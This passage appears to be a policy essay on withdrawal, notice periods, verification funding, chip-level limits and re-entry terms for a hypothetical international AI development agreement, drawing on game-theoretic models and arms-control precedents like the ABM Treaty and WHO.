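The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

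Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather be overtaken than restart such a race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so cooperation becomes possible, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The 18.9-month estimate is therefore a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last. The general result, that the response window would shrink as the stock of chips grows, is more convincing because it holds under most plausible assumptions. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive in the model, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

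### Comparing four, six and twelve months' notice

Gan does not model open withdrawal, so applying these catch-up times to a country that gives notice is a further inference. A follower that gives notice in month 12 of the pause can't resume development early if inspectors keep verifying the limits until its exit takes effect. But if it expels them on the day it gives notice, it could resume at once while the leader observes the pause for the rest of the notice period.

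**A follower gives notice in month 12 of a pause**

| Notice period | Exit takes effect | With verification: time from notice until the follower could catch up | Without verification: leader's position when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 16 | About 11.6 months | 4.6 months left before the follower catches up |
| 6 months | Month 18 | 13.1 months | 2.6 months left |
| 12 months | Month 24 | 17.7 months | Overtaken 3.4 months earlier |

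The catch-up time on the day of exit is about 7.6 months in month 16, 7.10 in month 18 and 5.74 in month 24. The third column adds the notice period to these figures, and all three totals are above the critical window of 6.89 months. The comparison is rough because the critical window reflects the cost of finding a secret programme, and a programme that a government has announced does not need to be found.

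A longer notice period helps the remaining party if there is verification, because that party can prepare and resume development on the day the other leaves, but without verification it restrains only the side that is still complying. If the follower gave notice and expelled the inspectors in month 24, a six-month notice period would be about a week too long, and a four-month period would leave the leader less than eight weeks after it ended.

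A notice period therefore protects the other members only if verification of the limits continues until the period ends. An exit clause should require this, and should free the others from the limits immediately if the departing country obstructs inspection. The country might dispute that it had obstructed inspection, so the clause would also need a simple test, such as whether the country has refused inspectors entry for 48 hours.

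If the leader withdraws, as the United States might, the same reasoning applies, but the windows may be shorter. In one variant, Gan assumes that the leader's growing stock of chips shortens the follower's response window too, from 12 months to 7.02 by month 12 and 3.86 by month 24. At that point, even four months of unverified notice would be slightly too long.

The length of notice also affects whether a new American president could cancel a withdrawal, as Biden did with the WHO. A notice period shorter than the WHO's twelve months would reduce that chance. If the period were six months, a successor could cancel only a withdrawal announced in the last six months of the previous term. If it were four months, a president who gave notice in early September of an election year would take the US out of the agreement before a successor took office.

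### If a breakout takes days

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a breakout might take much less time than the months that all of these comparisons assume. A country that broke a pause could immediately use all the software techniques the agreement had banned, and a secret project might have superintelligence within a week. As more companies and countries acquired enough chips and software, more of them could do this, and each would be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to.

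The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two estimates differ partly because a government might break out with much more than hidden chips, and partly because of disagreement about how much software improvements could achieve on the same hardware. If Forethought is right, a notice period gives the other members time to prepare before an exit, but they would have almost no time after it.

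One answer is to set the limit lower. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes basing the limit on how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. This follows the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post proposes two to three years, so that the true figure would probably be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong. Regulators could lower the limit on capability or on chips if someone published a more efficient training method.

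This makes more sense than a long notice period on its own, because it also gives the others time after the exit. But it would be very hard to achieve. The post estimates that AI capable of improving itself without human help is only one or two years away at the current pace, so a two-year breakout time would require undoing some of the progress already made. It suggests destroying the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models. But nobody can take back the freely downloadable models, which the post puts only six to eight months behind the leading ones.

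### Reasons for leaving

Both draft AI treaties contain a supreme-interests clause, and the ABM withdrawal showed how vaguely a government can describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. Negotiators could name in advance some of the events that would justify withdrawal.

President Clinton did something similar on his own for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has a supreme-interests clause with six months' notice. *Article IX*, an analysis of that clause on the Federation of American Scientists' website, quotes his statement that he would be prepared to withdraw, in consultation with Congress, if his officials could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to the American deterrent. Other countries therefore knew fairly precisely what to watch for. But this was only a statement of policy, and nobody has tested it because the treaty has never entered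 into force.

An AI agreement could reconcile Finke's four months with the longer period that the remaining members need by allowing the shorter notice only after named events. A member could leave on four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a data centre capable of exceeding the cap. For any other reason, it would have to give twelve months' notice. Governments would argue about the evidence, and a body run by consensus, like the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, might never confirm anything. A member could still leave on twelve months' notice, so a deadlock would delay its exit but not prevent it.

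### Duties that outlast membership

Scher and colleagues propose that departing members surrender chips. Existing treaties impose lighter duties on members that leave. Finke notes that under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country at war when its twelve months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over. Many investment treaties have a "sunset clause", which protects existing foreign investments for years after the treaty ends.

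During the Paris Agreement negotiations, AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries, proposed that a withdrawal take effect only after the country's current commitment to limit emissions had run out and it had met all its duties under that commitment. Governments chose one year's notice instead. An AI agreement could use AILAC's rule. A member that had promised to keep a cap until 2032 could then give notice at any time but would still have to observe the cap until that year. This comes close to a ban on early withdrawal and would have the same weakness, because a government determined to leave could simply stop complying.

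Governments also look for ways out of duties like these. *Breaking Free* (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, 2024) advises states that end investment treaties to also agree with their partners to neutralise the sunset clause. Doing the same in an AI agreement would be acceptable, because the duties exist to protect the other members, who could waive them.

Modest duties are more likely to survive an exit than sweeping ones. A former member would have its own reasons to protect its most powerful models from theft, and might keep reporting serious accidents if others did the same. But a country that left to develop AI faster than its rivals would be much less likely to let inspectors monitor that work.

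### Paying the inspectors

Inspectors matter most during the notice period, but a departing member may already have stopped paying by then, as the United States did at the WHO in 2025.

Members could pay their dues in advance. Suppose an inspection agency costs $400 million a year and the United States owes 22 percent, or $88 million. If every member kept two years' dues on deposit, the American share would be $176 million. The agency could then work through a twelve-month notice period and one more year without another American payment. Congress would have to approve the deposit and might later refuse to replenish it, but it could not immediately stop inspections by withholding money.

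Alternatively, each major power could pay for its own inspectors. The ABM Treaty worked roughly this way, since each side monitored the other with its own satellites. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that major states could oversee chip production themselves, either separately or alongside an international body. Neither China's nor America's inspectors would then depend on the other country's dues. But smaller countries could not afford their own inspectors, and a host government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

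### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie also examine how hardware could enforce an agreement. They would put an extra processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, in each advanced AI chip. In a verification-only agreement, this processor would let a country prove what its chips had been doing. The chips could still run anything, and other countries would have to respond to a violation themselves. In a stricter agreement, the processor would block forbidden work, and changing its rules would need digital signatures from all or most members.

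Locked chips would make a sudden exit much harder. A departing government could not remove the limits from its existing chips on its own, so it would have to manufacture unlocked ones, if it could. The time this took would serve as a notice period that the government couldn't cut short, giving other members time to react.

Even so, Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1, V is the value of winning a race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. A country gains by breaking the agreement if V × (1 − p) × q is greater than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, q has to be above about 74 percent for a country to gain.

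Under a verification-only agreement, the other side can restart as soon as it detects a violation, so q stays not far above one half. If q is 55 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74, and a country does better by staying. With locked chips, one country might secretly find a way around the locks while its rival's chips were still restricted. If that raised q to 80 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08, and the locks would protect the cheater by holding back its rival.

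The conclusion depends on how secure the locks are and how quickly a violation gives an advantage. Aarne and Petrie accept that a verification-only agreement could collapse very quickly, since everyone would still have unrestricted chips. It would also be unstable if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in April 2025. In their model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would probably prefer losing to a catastrophe, so the model may understate the temptation to race.

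The same formula shows how a change of president could lead to withdrawal. Suppose V is 1.5 and q is 70 percent. A president who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent values breaking the agreement at 0.945 and stays. A successor who puts it at 2 percent values breaking it at 1.03 and leaves, even though the chips and inspections haven't changed. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar objection to Plan A, arguing that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken the rules but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leadership and relative power change.

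Plan A is meant to reduce what a country gains by leaving. 80,000 Hours' interview with a co-author of the plan, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes how all computing power built since the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down, through switches held by rivals or data centres placed in third countries. MIRI suggests something similar. Destroying this computing power would also counteract the problem Gan identifies, because chips that accumulate during a pause shorten the response window.

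Somebody would have to decide whether the deal had broken down. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing power but has no real procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, one side might destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over a dispute that inspectors could have settled.

Other technical commitments would do less to prevent an exit. *Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI article, proposes that governments use AI agents that refuse to break a chosen treaty. It leaves open when such treaties should allow withdrawal. Each agent would follow whichever version of the treaty applies to its own state, so a state that lawfully withdrew would presumably free its agents from the treaty too.

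### Suspension and return

A party can also suspend its obligations without leaving. Russia did this with New START in 2023, accusing the United States of failing to comply, and remained a party until the treaty expired. Suspension keeps the treaty's institutions and text in place, so a later government can resume its obligations without negotiating a new treaty.

Suspension would work well for some parts of an AI agreement. A government in a dispute could suspend its payments or its participation in joint research and resume them later with little lasting harm. Suspending a limit on training is more dangerous, because a country could train a powerful model in a few months and then announce that it was complying again. An agreement could allow suspension of everything except the training limit and the inspections that verify it. To escape those, a government would have to give full notice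 of withdrawal.

Terms of return need to cover whatever the country built while it was outside the agreement. UNESCO and the WHO mostly had to settle the dues the US had left unpaid. Members of an AI agreement would have to find out how many chips the returning country had acquired and what it had trained. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, and the same condition would suit a returning member. The country could also place any model above the limit under joint control, or delete it.

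Generous terms for rejoining would encourage countries to return but also make leaving easier, as the WHO's 1956 discount on dues did. A reasonable compromise would be to readmit a country quickly but withhold its vote until inspectors had finished their work. To help the United States return, the agreement should also stay open to former members, and the Senate could state when it first consents that a later president may rejoin without another Senate vote. That would avoid the dispute that left it unclear whether a president could rejoin the Open Skies Treaty without new Senate consent.

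### When an exit could be reversed

An American exit from an AI agreement would resemble the US withdrawal from the WHO if the other members had good reasons to continue without the United States. They likely would if the agreement covered reporting accidents, testing models or sharing safety research. This work would be less useful without American companies but still worth doing, and a new president could bring the United States back within weeks.

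A cap on AI training agreed between the United States and China would resemble the ABM Treaty much more than UNESCO or the WHO. Each country would accept the limit because the other did, so China would have little reason to keep it after the United States left. A later US president who wanted to restore the cap would need China's agreement, and by then China might be ahead in AI or no longer interested. Including more countries in the agreement would help only if they could keep its institutions running and bring the two powers back together.

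A country that leaves could return more easily before it trains a model above the limit, because until then the damage is mostly political. Returning to the ABM Treaty became harder for the United States once it had put interceptors in Alaska. Giving up a model would be harder to verify than giving up an interceptor, because inspectors can watch workers dismantle the interceptor but can't be sure that a deleted model has no hidden copy. The researchers who trained the model would also remember how they did it.
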